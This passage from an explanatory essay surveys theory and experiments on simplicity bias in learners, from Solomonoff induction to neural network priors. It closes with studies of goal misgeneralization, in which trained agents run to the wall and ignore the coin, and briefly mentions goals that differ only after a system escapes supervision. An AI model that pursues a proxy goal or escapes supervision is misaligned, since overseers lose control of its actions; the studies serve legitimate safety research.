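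The problem is worse for agents that act, because their choices affect which data they see. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, which uses Solomonoff's predictor to choose the actions it expects to bring the most reward. They pick an arbitrary way of behaving, called a policy, and construct a language with a very short description of a world that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever once it deviates. An agent with this "dogmatic" prior won't deviate unless it expects almost no reward from following the policy.

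Suppose total reward runs from 0 to 1 and the agent starts out 99 percent sure of the punishing hypothesis. It then expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so it follows the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. As long as it does, the punishing hypothesis and the ordinary ones make the same predictions, so experience never changes the odds between them. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the policy gets only every third bit right, the agent will follow it forever and do worse than random guessing.

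Such a language is hard to dismiss as too contrived to matter, because the interpreter that lets it run ordinary programs adds only 7 bits in this example. The interpreter in the other direction is longer, since it has to contain the policy, but a policy such as "do nothing" is short. Leike and Hutter accept that these languages are unnatural and consider ruling them out by requiring short interpreters in both directions. They conclude that this only shifts the problem to choosing the language used for comparison.

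A better reply is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that Thompson sampling can alleviate the problem. The agent picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its current weight, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter discuss another agent, BayesExp, whose long-run average performance approaches the best possible whatever the language, but it must sometimes take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. An agent that avoids such risks may keep the bias it started with.

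### Neth's dilemma

No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, which he called a "gold standard". The usual response is that people can approximate it, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that this undermines the earlier response about languages, that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate. The convergence theorem applies to the uncomputable priors, but two computable approximations may never converge.

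The argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence that defeats it. The sequence starts with 0, and each later bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. A program can generate this sequence because the predictor's probabilities are computable. Yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, however many earlier bits it has received. For a predictor that treats every bit as a fair coin toss, the defeating sequence is all zeros.

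Each of these mistakes adds at least a quarter to the total squared error. If the program that generates the sequence is 1,000 bits long, the predictor exceeds Solomonoff's limit of 347 after about 1,390 bits. This illustrates a general result. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) reports that any predictor that meets the limit for every computable source must be uncomputable. So no agent that anyone could build has the guarantee that made the argument attractive.

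Neth points out that two approximations can each assign probability zero to a sequence to which the other assigns positive probability. By a theorem of Nielsen and Stewart, at least one of them must then assign positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards complete disagreement. Requiring all approximations to assign probability zero to the same sequences would restore convergence, but it would also rule out some computable patterns in advance, which Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid.

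Neth shows that convergence isn't guaranteed, but not how often it fails in practice. Two approximations might agree on everything anyone ever measures. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* describes language models as approximations of this sort. Even if that description is right, two such models could have different biases, so someone would have to examine each one to find out what it favours.

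### Success in an orderly world

Another argument is based on selection. The agents we meet have survived a process such as evolution, or engineers discarding designs that predict badly. To predict unseen cases well, an agent needs a bias that suits those cases. Our world is full of regularities that short programs can capture, so selection should favour agents biased towards such programs.

The no-free-lunch theorem supports the claim that success requires a suitable bias. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who tries to predict each morning whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, based on the bowls of previous days. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Each method gets all three days right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in three, and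 none right in one. If every history is equally likely, each method is wrong half the time on average, whether it expects a third bad bowl after two, expects a change, or ignores the past. Likewise, in the labelling problem described earlier, every learning algorithm gets half the unseen cases wrong on average if all labellings have equal weight.

David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorem, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree, because weighting all histories equally amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If all histories are equally likely, each bowl is like a fresh toss of a fair coin, and the earlier bowls can't help predict it. They conclude only that no method that works from data alone can succeed everywhere, so every such method has a bias.

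Equal weighting also makes compressible data rare, since fewer than one in a thousand strings of any given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) therefore turns to Kolmogorov complexity for a more reasonable prior. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) reports that a preference for low-complexity labellings is enough for learning on low-complexity data.

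Even if a simplicity bias is enough for an agent to learn well, it may not be necessary. A shopper descended from generations of fruit-eaters might expect an upper limit on softness from the start and choose mangoes better than a shopper who favours short rules in general. Selection favours whatever suits the tasks at hand, and a collection of specialised expectations could suit them as well as a general preference for short rules. We can't avoid this dependence on particular tasks by defining success as performance across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that for some choices of the language used to define the prior, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

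### What selection cannot see

The main gap in the selection argument is that it doesn't cover hypotheses that give the same output in every tested case. Two such hypotheses get the same score on any measure based on those outputs. A learner inclined towards one therefore has no advantage over a learner inclined towards the other, so selection can't favour either inclination.

In the earlier case of eight possible inputs, four labellings fitted all six training examples and differed only on the other two inputs. If a company tests ten thousand learning programs on those six inputs and keeps the best hundred, the survivors may favour any of the four labellings, because programs that lean towards different ones can all get perfect scores. The warehouse robot raises the same problem. A company could breed robots for many generations in buildings with the dock against the north wall without making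 them any more likely to aim for the dock than for the wall.

The best reply is that selection shapes general habits. Perhaps the robots' designs have also competed on thousands of other tasks where short and long hypotheses did give different results. If designs with a general preference for short hypotheses won those contests, they would still have that preference in the warehouse, even though no test there had shaped it directly. This is plausible, and probably the best theoretical reason to expect some simplicity bias in capable learners.

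But the same selection could have produced many different general habits. Preferences for short programs, for fast programs, and for rules about whatever the sensors detect most directly might all have led to the same choices on the earlier tasks, yet lead to different choices between the dock and the wall. The original problem then recurs, because the record may fit several habits. Assuming that selection produced the simplest of them would be circular, because that assumption already relies on the predictive razor.

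Selection can distinguish between hypotheses with the same outputs if they use different amounts of some resource. A robot that needs less memory or decides faster may be selected over another that makes the same decisions. This is a reason to expect hypotheses that economize on whatever resources selection penalized that particular learner for using, such as running time or the number of weights. As we have seen, these measures can rank hypotheses differently from program length.

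### A guarantee for short hypotheses

Learning theory seems to connect brevity with accuracy without any prior. Suppose a code gives each hypothesis a name before anyone looks at the data, and n examples arrive independently from one fixed distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis with a name of ℓ bits that fits all the examples has

error ≤ (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

where error is the chance of getting a new example from the same distribution wrong. For a 100-bit hypothesis, 10,000 examples and 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and the limit is (69.3 + 3.0) / 10,000, or about 0.7 percent. For a 10,000-bit hypothesis, the limit rises to about 69 percent, which is worse than guessing between two labels.

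The proof bounds the chance that any bad hypothesis fits the data by luck. A hypothesis that is wrong 1 percent of the time gets 10,000 examples right with probability 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ names of 100 bits. Even if all of them belonged to hypotheses that bad, the chance that any would fit the whole sample is less than 3 in 100 trillion. The 0.7 percent is the error rate at which this bound reaches 5 percent.

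The proof depends only on the number of hypotheses, as with Sterkenburg's small class of complicated rules. Kelly observes that a learner could satisfy the theorem by always choosing rules close to some very wordy one. The code must be fixed before anyone sees the data, because otherwise they could give a short name to whichever hypothesis fits.

The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same distribution. If no mango softer than 0.8 reaches the shopper, the rule with an upper limit of 0.9 and the rule with no upper limit have the same error. The theorem gives no reason to expect either rule to be right about a mango of softness 0.95.

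### Herrmann's objection and the reply

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann developed the point about counting into an argument against "Occam algorithms", which Blumer and colleagues introduced in 1987. An Occam algorithm runs quickly and returns a hypothesis that fits the sample and stays within a length limit, which may grow with the sample but more slowly. Blumer and colleagues proved that such an algorithm learns efficiently. Herrmann replied in 2020 that the proof needs only a limit on the number of candidate hypotheses, and described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that chooses from an equally large set of the *most complex* ones. He argued that both kinds of algorithm rely on an unstated assumption that the set contains something similar enough to the truth. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) summarises the dispute.

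Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that there may be no most complex hypotheses to choose from. Even a finite set of functions can have infinitely many representations, since a programmer can always write a longer program for the same function. A learner that starts with the shortest hypotheses and works upwards will eventually include the true one without knowing anything about it in advance. A learner that considers some other limited set needs a reason to think the truth is in it. Keinath-Esmail and Louis imagine a learner that considers only hypotheses whose code numbers come from an obscure formula involving Ramanujan primes. It would learn efficiently if the truth had such a number, but nobody could know that beforehand.

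This answers the Anti-Occam algorithm but doesn't restore the link between simplicity and truth, and Keinath-Esmail and Louis don't claim that it does. They regard length as a practical way to organise a search and say that any other whole-number scale with a lowest value could in principle replace it. They also discuss a partial converse by Board and Pitt, who showed in 1990 that for many types of problem, if any efficient learner exists, an Occam algorithm exists too. This means that someone could build an Occam algorithm for the problem, but the learner we actually have may work differently.

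The research behind Occam algorithms also gives a reason to doubt the strict form of the predictive razor. For some kinds of rule, finding the shortest hypothesis that fits the data is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Blumer and colleagues therefore did not require an Occam algorithm to find the shortest hypothesis. A learner with limited time might reliably find fairly short hypotheses but still miss the shortest.

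### Simple classes

In the defence of the razor described earlier, Sterkenburg measures the simplicity of a class of hypotheses by its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "good if softer than c" can label one mango either way, but they can't label the firmer of two mangoes good and the softer one bad, so their VC dimension is 1. Rules of the form "good if between a and b in softness" can label two mangoes in all four ways, but they can't label three as good, bad, good in order of softness, so their VC dimension is 2. VC dimension needn't match ordinary ideas of simplicity, since a class of sine curves with a single adjustable number has an infinite VC dimension.

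The argument concerns a learner that picks the hypothesis in its class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. If the class is simple, in the sense of having a low VC dimension, a modest sample makes it likely that the chosen hypothesis is almost as good as the best in the class. Someone who wants that assurance should therefore use as simple a class as they can. Sterkenburg stresses that the assurance is relative to the class, because even the best hypothesis in it may be bad.

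The VC dimension also makes clear why the argument can't decide between the two original mango rules. The single cut-off at 0.45 belongs to a class with a VC dimension of 1. The rule "good between 0.45 and 0.9" belongs to the class of two-cut-off rules, but also to the smaller class "good between c and 0.9", whose VC dimension is 1 as well. A shopper who had chosen either of the small classes in advance would get an equally strong guarantee. (How far such guarantees apply to modern neural networks is a separate problem.)

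### Bennett's challenge to short descriptions

Bennett (2023), in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, disputed even the practical advice to prefer short hypotheses because they generalise best. He calls a hypothesis "weak" if it is compatible with many possibilities. In one of his examples, the language allows six complete descriptions. A hypothesis made of one claim fits two of them, while a longer but weaker hypothesis, made of two claims, fits four.

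Bennett compared the two criteria on small problems in binary arithmetic. Each problem had 16 correct lines, with four bits of input and four of output. A program saw some of the lines and found both the weakest and the shortest hypothesis that fitted them. Bennett counted a success only if the hypothesis recovered all 16 lines exactly. The success rates were:

| Task | Lines seen | Weakest | Shortest |
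|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The gap is far too large to be chance with 14 lines of addition, but negligible with 6. The shortest hypotheses were also often nearly right, recovering 91 percent of the correct lines on average with 14 lines of addition, compared with 98 percent for the weakest. Bennett also proves that weakness is the best criterion, but his proof assumes that all tasks in his formal framework are equally likely, the same assumption that made no free lunch look so pessimistic. The experiments show that brevity can lose to another criterion in a small, orderly domain. They don't show what learners prefer without instructions, because Bennett instructed his program to choose the weakest or the shortest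 hypothesis.

### Predictions and advice

Solomonoff's theorem, the guarantee for short hypotheses and Sterkenburg's argument about classes are all advice to people designing learners about what they would gain from a certain bias, and on what conditions. An engineer who follows the advice will produce a learner with that bias, but a network whose bias comes from its architecture and optimizer won't necessarily have it.

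The argument from fading probabilities applies to every learner that spreads its belief over infinitely many hypotheses, but it doesn't show which of two particular goals is more likely. Only the selection argument yields a substantial prediction. Learners that succeed on many orderly tasks should have biases that suited those tasks, and it is reasonable to guess that these include a preference for compressible rules. This is good reason to expect the warehouse robot to navigate competently in a new building. It is a much weaker reason to expect the robot to head for the dock, or for the north wall, because that depends on whether a preference formed on other tasks carries over and on which measure of simplicity it follows.

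## What measurements on neural networks show

Theory gives some reason to expect capable learners to lean towards compressible rules, but it doesn't establish how strong that bias is in any particular learner. Researchers can measure the bias in small neural networks.

### Drawing networks at random

The usual method estimates each function's volume and treats it as the function's prior probability. We could work out the volumes by hand for the earlier model with two weights, but for a larger network the researcher estimates them by sampling. This means drawing the network's starting weights at random, recording the function that the untrained network computes, and repeating the process many times. The researcher then scores each function's complexity and checks whether simpler functions turn up more often.

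In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions that take seven bits and answer yes or no. Each function has 128 possible inputs, so a string of 128 answers describes it completely, and there are 2¹²⁸ such strings, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Their network had ten layers with 40 units in each hidden layer. They set its weights at random 100 million times and scored each resulting string by Lempel-Ziv complexity. If all functions were equally likely, 100 million draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice.

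The networks were far from this even spread. An earlier study by Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis had found that the probability of a function f stays below a limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the measured complexity and a and b are constants. Mingard and colleagues found the same kind of bias and report that other complexity measures give similar results. Like the Levin bound, this is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Of two fairly simple functions, the slightly more complex one could still have the larger volume.

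Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. This works against the bias towards simple functions. In the network with the strongest bias, each function's probability fell roughly as 2^(−K), so a random draw was about as likely to land at one level of complexity as at another. Mingard, Rees and colleagues wrote in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that the bias "exactly counteracts" the growth in the number of functions. Any one simple function is therefore much more probable than any one complex function, but simple functions as a group have no great advantage before training.

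### Weakening the bias

This cancellation depends on how fast probability falls with complexity. Suppose a function's probability halved with every two bits of complexity instead of every one. The 2²⁰ functions of complexity 20 would then have a combined weight proportional to 2²⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 2¹⁰, and the 2¹⁰⁰ functions of complexity 100 would have 2¹⁰⁰ × 2⁻⁵⁰ = 2⁵⁰. A random draw would be about a trillion times more likely to have complexity 100 than 20, even though each simple function would still be far more probable than each complex one.

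Mingard and colleagues produced a real case of this by changing the spread of the network's starting weights. The network's units used the tanh function, which maps any input to a value between −1 and 1. When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the network had the strong bias described above. When the standard deviation was 8, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the average probability was only 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so each of the simplest functions had a probability of about one in 30 trillion, and nearly all the functions drawn were complex.

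They then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until each network got every answer right, and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. For each target function they repeated the training from 1,000 random starts. The network with the weaker bias made many more errors on the unseen inputs when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit the training set did no better than chance.

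The strongly biased network usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the other usually settled on a more complex one. So the first network behaved much as the predictive razor implies, but lost some accuracy. In a further test, the researchers discarded every function above a set complexity limit. Raising that limit beyond the target's complexity made little difference to the strongly biased network, which seldom settled on the newly allowed functions, but the unbiased learner's errors grew steadily.

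These experiments varied the bias while keeping the data the same, so they are better evidence than a good test score alone. But a wider spread of starting weights may also affect how training proceeds, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of simplicity. Mingard and colleagues also tried to predict the results of training from the untrained networks. They multiplied the prior for each level of complexity by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training set. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs has a probability of roughly (1 − ε)^m of fitting m examples, so a function that is wrong on a tenth of inputs has about a 0.1 percent chance of fitting 64 examples. The predictions matched the complexity of the trained networks' functions well across three targets and several sizes of training set.

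The pattern was similar when the researchers trained networks on images, using 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10. Wider starting weights again led to more errors on new images, as did more layers. They couldn't calculate probabilities for individual functions at this scale, so they estimated how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed. When they replaced a quarter or half of the digits' training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the strongly biased network shrank.

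### Does training follow volume?

The results from random draws apply to trained networks only if gradient descent reaches functions roughly in proportion to their volume. Mingard and colleagues cite their own earlier study, which found that this holds to a first approximation. In 2022, Chiang and co-authors proposed a related "volume hypothesis", that among weight settings that fit the training data, those that also predict new data well take up much more volume, and that training finds them mainly for this reason.

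Earlier tests of the volume hypothesis gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until a network fit a training set of up to 32 examples, and these networks predicted worse than trained ones. Yang and co-authors used a method from physics on larger data sets and found that random solutions did about as well as trained ones or better. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) that the amount of data explained the difference.

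The experiments used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. The smallest had 75,958 weights, so it had 2^75,958 possible settings, far too many to check one by one. A program therefore moved through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, recording the training and test accuracy at each step. It penalized combinations of accuracies that it had already visited often, which made it less likely to return to them. Once it was visiting all the combinations about equally, the size of the penalties showed how many settings produced each combination. The longest runs took nearly four weeks.

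For the smallest network, the table compares the test accuracy of the most common kind of perfect fit with that of gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothes.

| Training examples | MNIST, random fit | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random fit | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
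| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 30 percentage points to 13.5, and on Fashion-MNIST it fell from 27 to 9. But in a deeper network on MNIST, the advantage grew from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

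This supports a weaker claim than the volume hypothesis. With 600 examples, gradient descent still outperformed random draws in every network Pakman and colleagues tried, by between 5 and 14 points, and nobody knows whether the gap would close with 60,000. They also point out that "generalizing well" depends on the test data, so they regard large volume as a consequence of a simplicity bias and not as a separate explanation. The results are a reason for caution in using random draws to predict what a network will adopt. With 30 examples, a prediction based on volume alone would have been badly wrong about how the trained network treats new images.

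### What the smallest weights compute

Engineers commonly use weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every training step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, asks which functions a network can compute with the smallest weights. The theorem is about networks that apply the same layers repeatedly, have unlimited working memory, and store each weight to a fixed precision. For these networks, as functions become more complex,

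smallest weight norm for f ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

where K(f) is now the Kolmogorov complexity of f. The unit is chosen so that a network whose non-zero weights all have the smallest possible size has a norm equal to the number of those weights.

The proof shows how to convert networks into programs and programs into networks. We turn a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights. If there are n of them, giving the position of each takes about log₂ n bits, so the program needs about n log₂ n bits. We turn a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of which weights in a large grid are zero, and adding a small circuit that reads the pattern and runs it. Each non-zero weight again carries about log₂ n bits. A function whose shortest program has a million bits therefore needs a norm of about 50,000.

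The theorem connects two of the measures that can otherwise disagree, but only in the limit. It guarantees that the ratio between the two sides approaches 1, which allows large absolute errors. For a program of about a million bits, ten more bits should raise the smallest norm by about half a unit, while a 1 percent error would be 500 units. So we can't use the theorem to determine which of two functions with nearly equal program lengths has the smaller norm. We can't use it to choose between programming languages either, because the constant that separates two languages becomes negligible in the ratio as K(f) grows.

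The result also concerns the best possible solution, and Musat doesn't claim that training finds it. Drawing weights at random doesn't produce the universal prior in any obvious way. Musat considers ever-larger looped networks whose weights are drawn independently. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, networks with small norms become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, almost all networks never output anything. Whether the first case still gives a sensible prior over programs is an open question.

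For networks without loops, the relevant measure may be circuit size rather than program length. Musat describes a 2025 result by Jacot that ties the weight norm of such networks to the size of a circuit. As we saw with odd and even strings, a short program can need a large circuit, so keeping the weights small could lead to different functions depending on whether the network loops. Writing out intermediate steps before answering is also a form of looping, and it lets language models run any program in principle.

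### Shortcuts and the amount of data

Image classifiers can often use any of several features to label a picture. In one well-known test, a network must tell water birds from land birds, and most water birds in the training pictures appear in front of water. The background is easier to use than the bird, but it gives the wrong answer when a duck stands in a field. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah et al., 2020) describes networks that relied on a simple feature and ignored a more complex one that would have predicted better.

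Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will make that choice. They treat it as a compressor that minimises

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe a predictor p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that p's errors cost. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a rule based on the background costs 200 bits and wastes 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on the bird costs 2,000 bits and wastes 0.1. With 1,000 examples, the totals are 700 and 2,100, so the background wins. The totals are equal at 4,500 examples, since 1,800 / 0.4 = 4,500, and beyond that the bird wins.

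Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. The digits were coloured, and colour partly predicted the answer. Each image also carried a watermark in its last column of pixels, drawn from a set of random patterns. The watermark predicted the answer well, but the network had to memorise each pattern separately. In the first experiment, networks relied on colour when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In the second, they relied on shape at moderate amounts of data but switched to the watermark when given more, which made them less reliable on images without the usual watermarks.

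Across all the settings tested, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The theory also treats each feature as a separate option, although real features overlap and combine.

The strength of that correlation depends on how the researchers measured L(p). They trained a network on data in which only one feature was informative and added up its excess errors until it had learned the feature. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The result is still informative, because it predicts which feature a network will use when several compete from how fast it learns each one alone. But it would hold equally well if the networks favored features that no programmer would call simple, as long as they learned those features quickly.

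The formula implies that when two features fit the training data equally well, as the warehouse robot's dock and north wall do, the network keeps the simpler one no matter how many examples it trains on.

*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends the opposite of Occam's razor for hard problems. If a problem took evolution millions of years and has puzzled engineers for decades, an easy solution that seems to work probably relies on a shortcut. The paper proposes starting with a deliberately weak network, because anything it can solve may contain a shortcut. This is advice about training, but it only makes sense if ordinary networks tend to take the easy solution.

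### A bias that engineers can change

The bias can vary between neural networks. Sterkenburg and colleagues report that Teney and co-authors argued in 2025 that it comes from the ReLU, the standard type of unit that blocks negative signals. Teney's group also argued that ReLU networks are close to ideal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables of data. Pakman and colleagues describe an earlier study by Teney's group, which found that the architecture gives most random networks a characteristic level of complexity, often a low one.

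The seven-bit experiments fit this account. Mingard and colleagues found that widening the spread of the starting weights greatly weakened the bias in networks with tanh units but made almost no difference in networks with ReLUs. They also could not make the bias much stronger than it was in ordinary networks.

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compares the forecasting model Chronos with its successor, Chronos-Bolt, which has the same underlying architecture and similar training data. Chronos reads one measurement at a time, while Chronos-Bolt usually reads them in patches of 16, and this alone makes Chronos-Bolt favour slow changes over fast ones. On a signal made of one slow wave and one fast wave, Chronos-Bolt with patches of 16 largely missed the fast wave, while a version with patches of one did much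 better.

The engineers had also changed how the model represents numbers and how training penalises its errors, and had checked these changes on standard benchmarks. Zhang and Gilpin later found that the older model was better at forecasting chaotic systems, where fast changes carry essential information. A preference for smooth, slowly changing predictions had looked like an improvement because such predictions scored well on the benchmarks. Yu and colleagues add that the biases that work best with fixed data and computing power probably aren't the best when both keep growing.

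### A missing theorem

Many researchers hope the simplicity bias can explain why large networks predict well. The guarantees of classical learning theory apply to learners that use a simple class of hypotheses. Zhang and co-authors showed in 2017 that image networks are not limited to such a class. They replaced the labels of the training images with random ones, and the networks still learned them almost perfectly. If training could reach only a simple class of functions, the networks would have failed to fit the random labels. Their error on new images was high because there was no pattern to find, but the same networks predict well when trained on real labels.

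According to the newer explanations, training picks a simple function from this enormous class. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this changes the meaning of "simple". The classical theorems are about classes of functions, while the new accounts describe individual functions with a low norm, a smooth shape or a short program, and they know of no similar theorem for these. They think that calling these functions "simple" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a routine use of Occam's razor.

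Some results seem to fill the gap. The guarantee in the last section sets a tighter upper limit on error for hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and Musat derives a similar limit from a network's weight norm. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that norm-based limits work by using the norm to pick out a class of hypotheses, and that compression-based limits are useful only if some compressible function happens to fit the data. Musat's formula illustrates the second point. For a network with a norm of 50,000 that fits all its data, the limit on error drops below 100 percent only after about 780,000 examples, even if we ignore a term of unknown size. Whether a network with a much smaller norm could fit the same data depends on the data.

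They suggest three ways to close the gap, all of which involve a claim about the data. The world may be simple, though they find this too sweeping to explain much. The way people collect and label data may put simple patterns into it. Or the explanation may differ from one field to another. Batterman and Woodward, for example, trace the success of image networks to specific statistical regularities in photographs, which may not amount to simplicity.

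The objection doesn't affect the measured bias, because counting functions in random networks doesn't rely on any theorem about good predictions. It does weaken attempts to apply that evidence to other quantities just because they are also called simplicity. Researchers have used the word for Lempel-Ziv complexity, weight norm and speed of learning, which are three different quantities. An experiment that finds a bias in one of them isn't yet evidence about the length of a goal's description.

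### From 128 inputs to advanced agents

The best evidence comes from networks with so few possible inputs that researchers can record a function's output for every one. An advanced agent has far too many possible inputs for anyone to write its behaviour down as a string and compress it. Mingard and colleagues expect simplicity bias to matter in large models too, but they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases "well beyond just simplicity". Their methods cover sorting inputs into categories, and they leave other kinds of prediction to future work. Pakman and colleagues say they aren't trying to model modern large-scale training directly.

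The experiments also start from random weights, whereas engineers usually train an advanced agent from a model that has already learned a great deal. Marty and colleagues suggest that such pretraining makes some complex features easier to learn, because the model already contains part of their structure. Random weights are then weak evidence of which goal later training will favour, since the relevant prior is that of the pretrained model.

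The method carries over best. In principle, engineers could adapt the coloured-digit experiment to the warehouse robot. They would take two copies of its pretrained network, train one to reach a dock that moves around and the other to reach the north wall with no dock in the building, and see which learned faster. The prediction would be that a robot trained with the dock against the north wall learns the faster goal. But engineers who can move the dock during training don't need the prediction. For goals that lead to different behaviour only after a system has escaped supervision, they would need a safe way to train each goal separately and a way to tell when the network had learned it.

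## What language models and trained agents adopt when several rules fit

The warehouse robot that heads for the north wall is invented, but researchers have studied a real agent in almost the same situation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else was worth any. The software generated many different levels, but in training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

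At least three goals fit this training equally well: get the coin, move right, and reach the end wall. Langosco and colleagues put the coin in random places to see which goal the agent had learned. The agent dodged enemies as well as before but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

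An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so the raw score can be misleading. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The trained agent may have scored higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right after passing it.

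Langosco and colleagues tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to reach the wall by letting it pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. But the agent also had a critic, a component that estimates how much reward is still to come and helps train the component that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The same training had therefore produced different proxies for the coin in the two components, moving right in one and reaching the wall in the other.

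We can explain this by simplicity after the fact. The component that chooses actions can do well by nearly always choosing "right", while the critic has to predict when the reward will arrive, and in training it always arrived next to the wall. Each may have learned something simple for its own job. But someone who had predicted beforehand that the agent would adopt the shortest of the three goals would have been wrong about one component or the other.

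### Moving some of the coins

When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it, and raising the percentage helped further. In a training set of 100,000 levels, the size used in the 2023 rerun, 2 percent is 2,000 levels. An agent that ignores the coin misses the reward in many of them, so, like the mushy mangoes, these levels are evidence that can outweigh a strong prior.

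Even so, many rules fit the mixed training perfectly. For example, an agent could seek the coin in levels that resemble those 2,000 and run right in all the others. The agents instead learned something much closer to "get the coin", which also worked in new levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, describes a similar result. Its agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then coped with coins anywhere in the level. "Run right for four-fifths of the level, then look for the coin" would have fitted the training just as well. These results favour the predictive razor, at least in the modest form that networks tend to avoid rules with arbitrary exceptions.

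Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to move a mouse through a maze to cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around that corner, using a different size of region for each agent. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but they still used location as a guide unless the region was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer always in the corner during training.

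Two-part description length allows for that, because a short rule plus a list of its errors can be shorter than a longer rule that makes none. But it also has to explain why placing the coin randomly in a few levels changed the CoinRun agents' behavior so much, while the maze agents kept relying on location even though the cheese's position near the corner varied throughout training. The reason may be how much longer "go to the cheese" is than "go to the corner" for this particular network. Nobody measured that before the experiment, so description length can fit both results, but it didn't predict them.

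### Yellow gems and spare keys

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place. The test offered a yellow gem and a red line, so the agent could match the colour or the shape but not both. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach it.

Counting English words doesn't show which feature is simpler, because "yellow" and "line" are one word each. Counting the operations needed to detect each feature works better. The agent sees the maze as pixels, and a single pixel is enough to show a colour, whereas recognising a diagonal line means comparing several. Someone who made this count could have predicted the result, although Langosco and colleagues don't report making such a prediction.

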